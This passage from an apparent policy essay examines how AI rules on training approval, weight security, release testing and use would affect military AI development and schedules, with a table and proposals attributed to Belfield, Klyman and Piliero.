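The total delay also depends on whether the company can work on its next model while regulators review the current one. If it can, a three-month review moves the whole schedule back once, but if each training run has to wait for approval of the last, the delays add up.

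This applies to the stronger rules that many safety advocates want, but not directly to SB 53 or the EU's AI Act, since neither makes a company wait for permission.

### Rules on training, release and use

A rule's effect on the armed forces depends heavily on the stage at which it applies:

| Stage | Example of a rule | Effect on military work | Would exempting military use help? |
|---|---|---|---|
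| Training | Approval before a large run begins | The military version arrives later or changes too | No, because the run comes before any use |
| Security | Protection of weights, reports from data centers | Inspectors may come close to secret work, but the models are safer from theft | Partly, but exempt sites could leave the shared weights exposed |
| Release | Tests or approval before public sale | Small if the government has early access, though lost sales reduce money for the next run | Yes |
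| Use | Yearly checks on AI that screens job applicants | Almost none | Yes |

Belfield describes how rules at several of these stages might develop. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval, as they do for rocket launches. Data centers would send usage reports. An auditor could send a coded challenge to random chips to learn whether they were busy, but not what they were working on. This would suit a site that does some military work, because the auditor would learn little about that work. Regulators might later decide whether a company could release a risky model.

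Klyman and Piliero suggest risk assessments in secure facilities before a model's release, similar to the oversight of research on dangerous viruses. The armed forces could comply fairly easily, since staff with clearances could do the testing and the military could use the model in the meantime. Rules on use are even easier for the military, although they may be the greatest disadvantage in the economic contest that Alexander describes.

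Approval before training is the hard case because neither early access nor a military exemption can avoid it. The delay would depend on how the review is designed. Belfield argues that the burden would be small because only a few companies do such training runs, once or twice a year, and they already plan them carefully. A two-week review that overlapped with the planning would cause almost no delay. But if a company had to stop frontier work during a review as long as the 18 months the NRC now has for a new reactor, it could lose most or all of a one-to-two-year lead.
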